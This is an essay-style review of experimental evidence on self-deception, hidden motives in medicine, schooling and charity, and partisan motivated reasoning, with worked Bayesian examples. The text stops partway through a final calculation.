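Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, proposed a way to separate the two explanations. One group would earn money for writing messages that persuaded others to support or oppose a social issue, and another just for summarising the arguments on one side. Both groups would spend time with one-sided material, but only the first would have someone to persuade. The published paper's title, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025), states their conclusion.

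If people who only summarise arguments change their minds as much as people who are trying to persuade someone, the persuaders' change of mind is not evidence of a motive. It may be an honest error, like Davidson's mistake about his guide. This objection applies strongly to the essays and debates, but less so to the contestants in Munich, who had not yet had to produce any arguments.

Defenders of Trivers could reply that people may have evolved to be bad at correcting for one-sided evidence because this made them more persuasive. That is possible, but the bias would then appear whether or not people had an audience, so experiments that vary the audience could not confirm this explanation.

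### Advisers who know better

People who want to impress others can also exaggerate knowingly. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021), Van Zant compared what advisers told clients with what they privately believed. In one experiment, 362 online workers predicted whether share prices would rise above a certain level and told a client how confident they were. The workers earned more if the client chose to pay for their advice. They then judged the same shares in private, with a reward for accuracy.

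Some advisers stated the chance that they could "accurately" predict the price, which drew attention to their skill. Others stated the chance that the price would end up above or below the level. Advisers given the first wording expressed more confidence in public, but the wording had no significant effect on their private answers. In another experiment, with 220 people, only some advisers earned more when clients hired them. This incentive also increased the confidence they expressed in public without significantly changing their private answers. Van Zant concluded that the advisers were deliberately promoting themselves.

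These results count against the idea that people always come to believe their own sales pitch, but they don't rule out self-deception as small as Schwardmann and van der Weele found. The combined effect in the Munich experiments was 0.31 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Van Zant's estimates for private beliefs were 0.14 and 0.07, but given the margins of error, the true effects could have been as large as 0.35 and 0.33.

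The timing also differed. Schwardmann and van der Weele asked about private beliefs while contestants still had someone to persuade, whereas Van Zant's advisers had already finished. The advisers may have briefly believed their exaggerations and then reconsidered. Or, having just told a client one number, they may have seen a second question about the same share as an obvious chance to be more honest.

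A further experiment suggests that exaggeration can be a habit, so even deliberate self-promotion may be poorly judged. Van Zant had 216 people make ten predictions each, with a computer program standing in for the clients. The program was less likely to hire advisers who had been confident and wrong. The advisers saw this happen, yet in the final round they were still more overconfident than people making predictions in private.

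### Overconfidence and status

A broader version of the theory holds that overconfidence helps people gain status. In 2012 the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported that people who wanted status more were also more overconfident about how they had done compared with others. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026) repeated this study as a registered report. The journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results, so an unexciting result couldn't keep the study from being published.

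The link between wanting status and overconfidence held up. People whose desire for status was one standard deviation higher were 0.19 standard deviations more overconfident, or 0.31 with a different questionnaire about status. But this correlation doesn't show that wanting status makes people overconfident. People who overrate themselves may want more status because they think they deserve it, or a third trait, such as narcissism, may produce both.

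The researchers therefore tried to change how much people wanted status by putting some in a competitive group and others in a cooperative one. Competition increased the desire for status by 0.34 standard deviations, and people who wanted status more were again more overconfident. But competition had no direct effect on overconfidence, and the link between wanting status and overconfidence is still only a correlation, since nobody assigned people their level of desire. The theory predicts all of these correlations, but the Munich experiments are better evidence for it because those researchers decided at random who had an audience.

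### How large are the effects, and do they last?

The effects are usually modest in the most direct tests. In seven earlier laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed, having a side to argue shifted people's judgements by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 among debaters. The biggest laboratory effects came from experiments involving lawsuits and commissions, where people also stood to gain if their belief was true. The two studies about people's own test scores found effects of only 0.31 and 0.11. Journals' preference for striking results may also have inflated the laboratory average.

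An audience also explains only part of people's overconfidence. It accounted for about a third of the contestants' overconfidence in the first Munich experiment and a little over half in the second. People who did not expect to persuade anyone were still overconfident. They may have had a habit of trying to impress others, but these experiments can't distinguish such a habit from simply liking good news.

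When debaters at the online tournaments answered questions about the same facts again on the second day, about 80% of the bias present after the debates remained, even though they had taken part in at least one unrelated debate since. Nobody tested them again after they went home. Feedback gradually reduced the inflated predictions in the answer-key experiments, but debaters rarely get such clear feedback on their opinions.

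Years of arguing for the same thing might have a much more lasting effect. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that Canadian financial advisers put their own money into the same kinds of expensive, poorly performing funds that they sold to clients. The advisers kept doing so after they had left the industry and had no clients to convince. They evidently believed in these funds sincerely, but they may have done so before they made any sales, since people who believe in such funds are probably more willing to sell them.

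## Do medicine, schooling and charity run on motives people deny?

Simler and Hanson argue that hidden motives shape whole institutions, such as hospital systems and universities. Researchers can test individuals by giving some an audience and withholding it from others, but they can't do that to an institution, so Simler and Hanson need another kind of evidence. Hanson told Wiblin and Harris that, in each of ten areas of life, he and Simler start with the purpose people usually give and collect facts that are puzzling if that is the real purpose. They then look for another motive that better explains those facts, and conclude that it is the stronger one, though not the only one.

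Hanson doesn't expect anyone to accept all ten cases, because most people hold some area of life sacred. But he thinks someone who accepts eight should agree that hidden motives are common. He grants that the evolutionary theory makes hidden motives plausible without showing where they operate, so the argument depends on the individual cases.

### Medicine as a gift

When Charles II of England fell ill in February 1685, his physicians blistered his scalp, prodded him with a red-hot poker and attached pigeon droppings to his feet. He died soon afterwards. The physicians may have believed in these treatments, but Hanson suspects they also needed to show the king and the public they had done everything they could.

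Hanson set out the theory behind this suspicion in *Showing that you care* (2007). Our ancestors relied on allies when they were sick or hurt but couldn't be sure which ones were loyal, and caring for someone through an illness was good evidence of loyalty. People therefore evolved to give care generously, to want others to notice, and to feel reassured when they received it. Hanson compares modern medicine to chocolates on Valentine's Day. The buyer spends enough to stand out from someone who cares less, regardless of how hungry the other person is. He also gains little by finding excellent chocolates if nobody else knows how good they are.

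If medicine works like this, people should buy more than their health requires and take little interest in its quality unless information about it is public. Hanson thinks they do both. Regions that spend more on medicine are not healthier on average, and people worry much more about access to doctors than about exercise, sleep or clean air, which he thinks have larger effects on health. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein found in 1998 that only 12% of the heart-surgery patients they surveyed in Pennsylvania knew before their operation about a public guide to surgeons' and hospitals' death rates.

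These facts also have ordinary explanations. Some regions may spend more because their residents are sicker. A patient may leave the choice of surgeon to her cardiologist, who knows more than she does. And insured patients pay only part of the price, so they will accept treatments they wouldn't buy at full price. But before choosing between explanations, we need to know whether the extra medicine really does so little.

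### Two experiments with insurance

*The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006) summarises a study that the research institute RAND ran between 1971 and 1982. RAND enrolled more than 7,700 Americans under 65 and assigned their families to insurance plans at random. Some families got all their care free, while others paid 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill up to a yearly limit. Total spending on care was about 30% lower for people who paid 95% than for people with free care, mainly because they went to the doctor less often, but their health was no worse on average.

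But the poorest and sickest 6% did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions measured, including high blood pressure. *How Free Care Reduced Hypertension in the Health Insurance Experiment* (Keeler, Brook and colleagues, 1985) reported that free care lowered diastolic pressure, the lower of the two readings, by 1.9 points among people with hypertension and by 3.5 points among those with low incomes.

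People who had to pay cut useful and useless care about equally. In a given year, 28% of adults with free care sought treatment for acute conditions that doctors treat very effectively, compared with 19% of those with cost sharing. For conditions where treatment rarely helps, the shares were 11% and 7%. Both shares were about a third lower with cost sharing. We would expect this if patients can't tell good medicine from bad. Hanson's theory also allows for it, since a giver has little reason to find out what works if the recipient doesn't know either.

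In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. *The Oregon experiment* (2013) used data from about two years after the lottery to compare 6,387 adults who had won the chance to apply with 5,842 who had not. According to *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Medicaid added 2.7 doctor visits a year to the usual 5.5 and cut the rate of depression from 30% to about 21%. It made no statistically significant difference to blood pressure, cholesterol or glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar.

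But the study was too small to detect the effects that doctors would expect. Medicaid increased the share of people taking diabetes drugs by 5.4 percentage points. If those drugs lower glycated haemoglobin by about one point in the people who take them, the average for the whole group should fall by:

0.054 × 1 ≈ 0.05 points

The study could easily have missed a change that small. It also couldn't rule out an average fall in diastolic pressure of up to 2.65 points, and free care in the RAND experiment had lowered the average by only 0.8 points. So Oregon's results are compatible with RAND's finding that free care improved blood pressure.

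### Hanson against Alexander

In 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accused Hanson of believing that medicine doesn't work. Hanson denied this in *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, saying his claim was about marginal medicine, the additional care that some people get and similar people don't. Vaccines and emergency surgery save many lives, but spending $7,000 a year on each person instead of $5,000 may achieve little. He added that people in Oregon reported most of their improvement in health before they had received any treatment. That fits the idea that medicine reassures people, but relief at no longer fearing a huge bill could also explain it.

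In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, Alexander argued that insurance experiments are a poor way to find out whether medicine works. He imagined testing whether guns kill by giving a thousand people vouchers for guns and counting murder convictions two years later. Three extra convictions would not be statistically significant, but that would not show that guns are harmless. Researchers have tested many treatments directly in clinical trials and found that they work. Hanson distrusts much of this research because journals prefer positive results. Alexander replied that leading journals have required researchers to register trials in advance since 2005.

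Larger studies of insurance have found that it saves lives. Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin studied 4.5 million American taxpayers whom the government could penalise for lacking insurance. The tax authority sent most of them a letter about the penalty but left out about 600,000 at random. The letters increased coverage by an average of 0.23 months per person over the next two years. Among people aged 45 to 64, they also reduced the risk of dying by about 0.06 percentage points, a difference that chance would produce about 1% of the time.

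Hanson objected that the result depended on the choice of ages. The researchers had tried five other age ranges, and only one gave a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Their preferred estimate also implied that each month of insurance cut deaths by about 10%. Over two years, that would reduce insured people's death rate to about 8% of the rate for uninsured people (0.899²⁴ ≈ 0.08), which is not believable.

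Goldin answered in an email that Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. He said the researchers had focused on older people because they die more often and were more likely to buy insurance after getting a letter. Later months of insurance might not help as much as the first few, so Hanson couldn't simply multiply the effect. Goldin also pointed out that death rates in the two groups were similar before the letters went out and then diverged, while the letters made no difference to people who already had insurance. He considered the study strong evidence that insurance saves lives but weak evidence about how many, which seems right.

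Wyse and Meyer (2025), in *Saved by Medicaid*, used records of about 37 million low-income adults to study what happened when states opened Medicaid to more people. Enrolment rose by 12 percentage points and deaths fell by 2.5%. If the whole benefit went to new enrollees, their risk of dying fell by:

0.025 / 0.12 ≈ 21%

NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) estimates that expanding Medicaid saved about 27,400 lives. States were not randomly assigned to expand it, so other differences between states may explain part of the difference in deaths. But Wyse and Meyer registered their analysis plan in advance, so they are unlikely to have searched for a flattering result.

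These studies refute any general claim that additional medicine is useless. They are weaker evidence against the claim Hanson says he is making, because they concern people who would often have had no insurance, whereas even the least generous RAND plan protected families from very large bills. Medicine seems to do a great deal for people who have had little of it, but it is still unclear how much good the last few thousand dollars of medical spending do for everyone else.

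Alexander also thinks that lots of medicine is useless, and observes that Britain spends about half as much per person as the United States for roughly equal health. He blames excessive testing, treatments that doctors give to please patients, and treatments that are unlikely to work. Hanson's *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine* suggested ways for people to identify marginal treatments, such as asking how strongly their doctor recommends one or whether they would pay for it themselves. Alexander then apologised for being suspicious of Hanson's position and called it reasonable, though he still disagreed about the insurance studies.

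The advice to ask what people would pay for with their own money could be dangerous. Amitabh Chandra, Evan Flack and Ziad Obermeyer studied older Americans whose drug costs suddenly rose. Those at high risk of a heart attack cut back more than others on the drugs that would help them most, such as statins, and deaths increased. In a survey of 65-year-olds, only a third thought that stopping their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences.

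### Ignorance, love or display?

Hanson argues that ignorance can't explain why people buy too much medicine, because an ignorant patient should miss useful treatments about as often as she accepts useless ones. Wiblin suggested that errors could run in one direction because people see a doctor when they feel worst. Most would have improved anyway, so medicine looks more effective than it is. Hanson replied that people would then overspend on every kind of adviser, including romantic ones, and they don't. This reply is weak because romantic advisers have no successes comparable to vaccines and antibiotics. People have good reason to trust doctors and may trust them too much.

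Doctors who are patients themselves provide better evidence against ignorance as the explanation. Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena found that doctors did only slightly better than other patients at getting recommended care and avoiding care of little value. If ignorance were the main problem, doctors should have done much better, unless even they defer to whoever is treating them.

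Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Atul Gupta found that American spending on pets' health has grown quickly and often peaks at the end of life, much like spending on people. Few owners have insurance for their pets, so insurance doesn't fully explain this pattern. The owners may be spending the money to show others that they care, or only because they want to help their pets.

This difference matters because *Showing that you care* assumes that our ancestors honestly cared about their allies. Suppose Dana pays for a pointless scan because she loves her father, and evolution favoured such love because it won people allies. Winning allies is then a distal motive, and the love she is aware of is genuine. Showing that she has a hidden motive would require evidence that she also wants people to see her caring.

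Suppose she privately learns that a cheaper, less famous hospital gets better results. She should choose it if she mainly wants her father to recover, but if she mainly wants to show that she cares, she should hesitate unless her family also knows about the results. In *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), Hanson similarly predicts that people would pay more attention to which medicines work if their audience knew more about it. An experiment that varied who received the information would separate the two motives much better than another puzzle about medical spending.

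### Paying for the diploma

Simler and Hanson take their account of schooling from Caplan's *The Case Against Education* (2018). Students forget most of what they learn and rarely use the rest, yet bartenders with degrees earn more than bartenders without them. While working near Stanford, Hanson sat in on classes there without registering. Nobody minded, and one professor wrote him a letter of recommendation. Hanson says that the final year of high school or college raises people's pay about three times as much as other years do, though they don't learn three times as much in it. Economists call this the sheepskin effect. Caplan thinks graduates earn more because they have shown employers that they are intelligent, conscientious and willing to conform.

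The free classes don't favour this explanation over the usual one. Even if school did nothing but teach useful skills, employers would need a way to tell who had learned them, so students would still pay for the certificate. The sheepskin effect is better evidence, but people who leave just before graduating differ from those who finish. They may have been learning less or had problems that also hurt them at work.

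Damon Clark and Paco Martorell avoided this problem in 2014 by comparing students who had barely passed the exam for a high school diploma with students who had barely failed it. The two groups were almost equally able, but those who passed were more likely to get the diploma. The diploma had little or no effect on their earnings. But John Tyler, Richard Murnane and John Willett had earlier found that the GED, a certificate for people who leave high school early, raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10% to 19%, though it had no clear effect for minority dropouts. They compared people with the same score in American states with different pass marks, where some got the certificate and others did not.

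Caplan's best guess is that signalling accounts for about 80% of what people earn from education. In a 2022 study of Norwegian school reforms, Gaurab Aryal, Manudeep Bhuller and Fabian Lange estimated 30% and attributed the other 70% to higher productivity. Their estimate is more reliable than a guess, but it concerns extra years of compulsory schooling, and signalling may matter more at university. Schooling also seems to improve general thinking ability, even if students forget the details. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of schooling raised IQ by roughly one to five points.

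Students aren't obviously hiding anything, however large the signalling share is. In a 2012 survey by the University of California, Los Angeles, 88% of American first-year students said getting a better job was a very important reason to attend college. They may not know whether employers will pay for their skills or for their diploma, and they have little need to know.

Hanson finds it suspicious that students know so much about their dormitories and meal plans, yet choose their subjects knowing almost nothing about what graduates in those subjects go on to do. But his theory doesn't easily explain this either, because someone trying to impress employers, even unconsciously, should want to know which subjects impress them. The students' ignorance is easier to explain if many of them go to college because their friends and parents expect it, and give little thought to what comes afterwards.

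### Giving where people can see

Donors rarely check whether a charity does any good, and many spread small gifts over several charities instead of finding the best one. Highly paid lawyers serve soup to the homeless when an hour's pay could hire several people to do it. Simler and Hanson think that donors give this way to show empathy to potential friends. Someone who can't help responding to the suffering in front of her will probably help her friends too, but someone who searches the world for the neediest person probably won't, because her friends will rarely be the neediest.

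Some donors seem indifferent to effectiveness. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested fundraising letters for the charity Freedom from Hunger and found that adding scientific evidence of its impact did not raise donations overall. Among recent donors, those who had given large amounts became more likely to give, while those who had given small amounts gave less.

But many donors may not realise how much charities differ in effectiveness. In 2020 Lucius Caviola and colleagues found that ordinary people thought the best charities helping the global poor were about 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while experts put the figure at about 100. When the researchers told people how large the difference was, they gave more to the most effective charity. Ignorance therefore explains part of why people give to less effective charities. Risk aversion could explain why they spread their gifts, since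 a donor who wants to be sure of helping somebody may sensibly give to five charities, even though giving to the best one would do more good on average.

An audience makes people more generous, but usually not by much. Adriaan Soetevent had Dutch churches collect money in open baskets instead of closed bags, so that neighbours could see each gift. Gifts to outside causes rose by about 10% at first, but the effect faded. Alex Bradley and colleagues pooled 117 papers in 2018 and found a correlation of only 0.14 between being observed and behaving generously.

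Social pressure can matter more when a fundraiser is at the door. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier left flyers at some homes announcing when a fundraiser would visit. When the flyer included a box that people could tick to avoid the visit, donations fell by 28% to 42%, mostly because people made fewer small gifts. So pressure accounts for much of this kind of giving. But people who tick the box seem to know that they would have given only because someone asked, so their motive isn't very well hidden.

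Hanson also told Wiblin and Harris that people are most eager to give time and money when they are very young, though they could do more good later, with more money and experience. He said this is because people form most of their relationships when young, so they most need to show empathy then. But the pattern his theory easily explained doesn't exist, at least for volunteering. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2015 that Americans aged 35 to 44 were the most likely to volunteer and those aged 20 to 24 were the least likely.

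### What would count against a hidden motive?

Wiblin raised this general problem by asking Hanson whether, if people avoided doctors, he could say they were trying not to look weak. Hanson replied that a simple version of any theory can explain almost anything. Error, for example, can explain any behaviour. He thinks we can choose between theories by looking at details, such as the extra pay people get for completing a degree.

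Puzzling details strongly support a hidden motive only if rival theories don't predict them too. Suppose a fact has a probability of 0.8 if people have the hidden motive and 0.2 if they are well informed and pursue the official purpose. The fact then favours the hidden motive by 4 to 1, and ten independent facts like it would favour it by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. But if the fact has a probability of 0.7 when people pursue the official purpose and are often ignorant, it favours the hidden motive over that explanation by only 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 to 1, and ten such facts favour it by less than 4 to 1. Most of the puzzles about medicine and charity look more like the second case.

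Simler and Hanson also choose their facts because the official purpose fails to explain them. A fair count would include the facts it explains well. For instance, people go to the doctor when they feel ill, and they usually take their antibiotics at home, where few people see them do it.

Caplan's Econlib review called the book "fundamentally right", but he thinks Simler and Hanson are sometimes too quick to find a use for strange behaviour. He complained that they often forget to ask when a behaviour is useful and to whom. His main example is religion. Simler and Hanson suggest that boring sermons let churchgoers prove their loyalty by sitting through them, but Caplan points out that huge churches with charismatic preachers are thriving. He also doubts that beliefs are as secondary as the book suggests, since Luther's and Calvin's doctrines helped to start a century of wars.

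No one has said how to measure what share of a person's motives is hidden. In his conversation with Cowen, Hanson guessed that signalling accounts for "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour in rich societies. Even if he were right, that figure wouldn't show how much is hidden, because people can signal openly, as many students do.

It would count against a hidden-motive account of a behaviour if people behaved much the same when nobody could find out, if private information about what works changed their choices as much as public information did, or if they readily admitted the supposedly hidden motive. The evidence about charity is fairly unfavourable on the first test, since most generosity seems to continue when nobody is watching. Simler and Hanson could reply that people evolved a general habit of giving because someone was usually watching. But they would then give up the prediction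 that distinguished their theory from an explanation based on ordinary kindness, and would need to find another.

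## Is partisan bias caused by motives or by different information?

Ignorance explains many of the puzzles about medicine and charity about as well as a hidden motive does, and research on politics has the same problem. American Democrats and Republicans disagree about plain facts, such as whether crime has risen, and most of them seem to mean what they say. Party loyalty may bias how they treat evidence, or they may follow different news, trust different people, and reason honestly from what they have heard.

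### Two honest people and one report

Suppose Maria gives an 80% chance to the claim that a job-training policy works, and Paul gives it 20%. Both think an unfamiliar source is equally likely to always report the truth or to choose its report by tossing a coin. The source then reports that the policy fails.

A reliable source would report failure only if the policy really fails, and Maria thinks the chance of that is 0.2. A coin toss would produce the same report half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the source is reliable is now:

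Maria: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29

Paul: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

They started with the same opinion of the source, and now Paul trusts it twice as much as Maria does. It looks as if Maria is dismissing bad news, but no motive is involved. She also takes the report seriously. If the policy works, only a coin toss could have produced the report, so its chance was 0.25. If the policy fails, its chance was 0.75. Their new beliefs in the policy are:

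Maria: (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

Paul: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08

Another person, Lena, might also start at 80% but mark the source down to 29% because she can't bear the policy to fail. Her answers would match Maria's exactly. This is called observational equivalence, which means that two theories predict the same data, so the data can't show which is correct.

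### The older experiments

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and said afterwards that it held its original view more strongly. In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported something similar with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People easily accepted arguments for their own side, looked for faults in opposing ones, and held stronger opinions after reading a balanced set.

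In 2018 Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, that gave people information as similar as possible except for which political side it favoured. People tended to treat the information more favourably when it suited their side. The average correlation was 0.245, with little difference between liberals and conservatives.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's main criticism of experiments on partisan bias, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, is that when researchers change whether a piece of information suits a person's party, they usually also change whether it fits what that person already believes. For example, people tend to support a policy once they hear that their party does, but anyone who trusts their party's judgement has an honest reason to do that, and most of these experiments would still count them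 as biased.

People's values can cause the same confusion. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) discusses an argument that Taber and Lodge showed their participants. The argument played down handgun accidents on the grounds that they had killed fewer than 15 children under six. A supporter of gun control might reject this because she thinks 15 dead children is a lot, whatever her party's position.

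Lord and colleagues knew that it can be reasonable to doubt a surprising study, but they thought the students were wrong to grow more certain after reading mixed evidence. Maria and Paul don't do this, since both lose confidence in the policy. But the students had only reported how they thought their opinions had changed. When Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave large samples of Americans evidence on similar topics, people on both sides generally moved towards the evidence. Kim notes the same pattern in several recent experiments. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra have shown that even people who care only about accuracy can move further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence.

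The psychologist Keith Stanovich has replied to such critics that the motive may have acted earlier. Perhaps Maria reached 80% because she wanted the policy to work. Williams believes that partisan bias is real, but he rejects this defence because an experiment that starts with people's existing beliefs can't show where those beliefs came from. He is right, so the older experiments provide much less evidence of motivated reasoning than their number suggests.

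### A message with nothing to learn from it

One way around the problem is to give people a message that would teach an honest reasoner nothing. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked Americans nine factual questions with political implications. For one question, participants read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and estimated the figure for 2016. They gave their median, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

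Each person then received a message saying that the answer was greater or less than her guess. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. She had to say how likely the message was to have come from True News.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and says the answer is equally likely to be above or below that. True News would send the message "greater" if the answer was above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer was below 60. The message is therefore equally likely to come from either source, and she should trust "greater" exactly as much as "less". But a high murder rate reflects badly on Obama, so a partisan motive would make her trust "greater" more.

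Among the 987 people who passed attention checks, those who preferred one party thought that messages favouring it were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it, with a margin of error of about one point. The bias appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people's trust in the messages fell in between. Thaler found the bias again a year later with new participants.

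Accurate answers raised participants' chances of winning a $10 bonus. Half of the participants could also revise their guesses after seeing the message, and they followed it more often when it favoured their party. People who answered only to show support for their party would have had no reason to do this, because their first guess would already have shown that support.

The participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on political questions, though not on neutral ones. True News always points from a person's guess towards the right answer, and Fake News always points away from it, so people put more trust in messages that made their existing mistakes worse. We would expect this if the motive that biased their trust had also helped to produce those mistakes. This is some evidence for Stanovich's idea that people's starting beliefs are themselves motivated.

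The bias is small for any one message. On average, people gave a welcome message about a 62% chance of being true and an unwelcome one 53%, so the motive moved the odds up or down by roughly a fifth. If Maria had a motive of that size, she would give the source a 25% chance of being reliable instead of 29%, and end up 60% confident in the policy instead of 57%. The effect could build up over years of unwelcome reports.

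The test's main weakness is that it relies on people reporting their medians accurately. Suppose the Republican thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the answer is above her guess. If she reasoned honestly, she would then give "greater" a 54.5% chance of being true and "less" a 45.5% chance, which would account for the whole 9-point gap. First guesses that slightly favoured the other party would be enough to produce it. Thaler considers this possibility and finds no sign of it. For example, people didn't spend longer thinking about messages they liked. Partisans also have no obvious reason to lean towards their opponents, unless they want to seem fair-minded.

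### Giving people a motive at random

Assigning people to new teams lets researchers test for bias without the years of political information that real partisans bring to the laboratory. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) randomly assigned identities to 1,411 American adults across two experiments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, some participants took a fake personality test that supposedly showed whether they belonged on Team Spain or Team Greece, while others had no team. Participants then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

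The researchers measured separately how well people could tell true statements from false ones and how readily they called any statement true. Suppose a member of Team Spain accepts 80% of the true statements that flatter Spain and 50% of the false ones. She accepts 50% of the true statements that flatter Greece and 20% of the false ones. By the usual statistical measure, she is equally good at telling true from false in both cases, but she more readily accepts statements that flatter Spain, whether or not they are true.

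Hubeny and colleagues found that people randomly assigned to teams needed less convincing when a statement favoured their own team, even though the teams didn't differ in what they had known beforehand. Because the assignment was random, different news sources or experience can't explain the result.

But the members of Team Spain may have been playing along with a game, or guessing in their team's favour when they didn't know the answer. Insincerity probably doesn't fully explain bias about unfamiliar claims, at least in real politics. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, studied 1,344 conservative and liberal Americans and found that partisan belief in such claims largely persisted when people were paid for accuracy. Those people had real political identities, though, and may have been relying on what they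 already believed.

Kim used real parties and varied how hostile people felt towards the other side. In two experiments with 6,020 participants in total, Democrats and Republicans read information for or against the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. Under calm conditions, members of both parties changed their minds in the same direction and often ended up closer together. Their changes in opinion matched a simulation of unbiased Bayesian updating almost perfectly, and they forgot welcome information as quickly as unwelcome information.

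But when Kim first made randomly chosen people feel hostile towards the other party, or when the message itself contained insults, people became more receptive to information that suited their side and less receptive to the rest. The two parties then disagreed more after reading the same thing. The effect of the insults is ambiguous, because an honest reader might also trust an insulting message less. The effect of the earlier hostility is better evidence of a motive, because making people hostile gave them no new information about health insurance, though it may have reminded them of old reasons to distrust their opponents.

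### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Few sources of political information are always right or always wrong. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) tested people by varying the order of ordinary endorsements and arguments.

In Bayesian updating, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by some factor, so the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. Say a voter starts at even odds that a proposal is good. Her party's endorsement doubles the odds and an argument against the proposal halves them, so she ends at even odds whichever she sees first. Now suppose she discounts criticism of anything she knows her party supports. If she sees the endorsement first, the argument might cut the odds by only a quarter, leaving them at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If she reads the argument first, she doesn't yet know her party's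 position, so she gives the argument full weight and ends at 50% after seeing the endorsement.

In the first experiment, 1,500 Americans who identified with a party considered six real ballot propositions, such as a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully list two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, or the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposition, either before or after seeing the list of politicians.

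People were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposition when they saw that their own party's politicians supported it, rather than the other party's. This effect was more than twice that of reading a favourable reason instead of an unfavourable one. People also rated reasons that fitted their existing opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Earlier researchers had often treated such patterns as signs of motivated reasoning. But endorsements did not matter more when people saw them first. Their estimated effect was 0.8 points smaller in that case, and the margin of error ruled out an increase of more than about one point. People were also no better at remembering reasons that suited their party.

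The second experiment, with another 1,500 people, left out political parties. Participants had to write an argument for or against a proposition, and earned a bonus if it was more persuasive than someone else's. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others only afterwards. People arguing in favour ended up more likely to support the proposition than people arguing against it, by about 7 points among those who learned their side afterwards and nearly 12 points among those who knew it from the start.

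That is the order effect missing from the first experiment, and it agrees with the earlier finding that students playing the two sides in a lawsuit disagreed more if they knew their roles before reading the evidence. About half of the effect seems to have arisen while people were still reading. But Little and Nunnari hadn't planned that analysis, and people who knew their side were not clearly better at remembering information that helped it.

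As with the essays and debates described earlier, people may have overrated their side only because they were looking for points they could use. So the second experiment shows that having to argue changes how people take in information, but it doesn't prove that they are deceiving themselves.

The null result in the first experiment has limits too. A voter who reads an argument and later learns that her party disagrees with it might then dismiss it. She would be biased whether she learned her party's position before or after reading the argument, and the experiment would not detect the bias. Little and Nunnari think people rarely re-examine evidence this way, which is plausible but hard to check. Their method also can't detect a motive that affected only what people believed before the experiment.

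### Learning whom to trust

*Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments that tested whether partisans trust their own side because they honestly think it is more reliable or because they want to protect their identity. In the first case, they should stop trusting it more when they see that it isn't more reliable, while in the second they should continue. An earlier version of the work, *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions* (Lois, Tsakas and Riedl, 2023), describes the procedure. In each round, Democrats and Republicans estimated something, received information from a member of one party or the other, and revised their estimate. Feedback gradually showed them which sources were accurate.

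At first, people relied more on sources from their own party, especially if they strongly disliked the other one. With experience, this bias shrank or reversed, and people came to rely on whichever sources were accurate. They learned just as well about political topics as about neutral ones, and paying them for accuracy made no difference. They learned less well when the feedback made it harder to tell which sources were reliable.

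A Bayesian would behave in much the same way. Say that a reliable source is right 80% of the time and an unreliable one 50%, and that a Democrat starts out 80% sure that a Democratic source is reliable. Each correct answer multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the source gets five out of ten right, the odds fall from 4 to:

4 × 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.43

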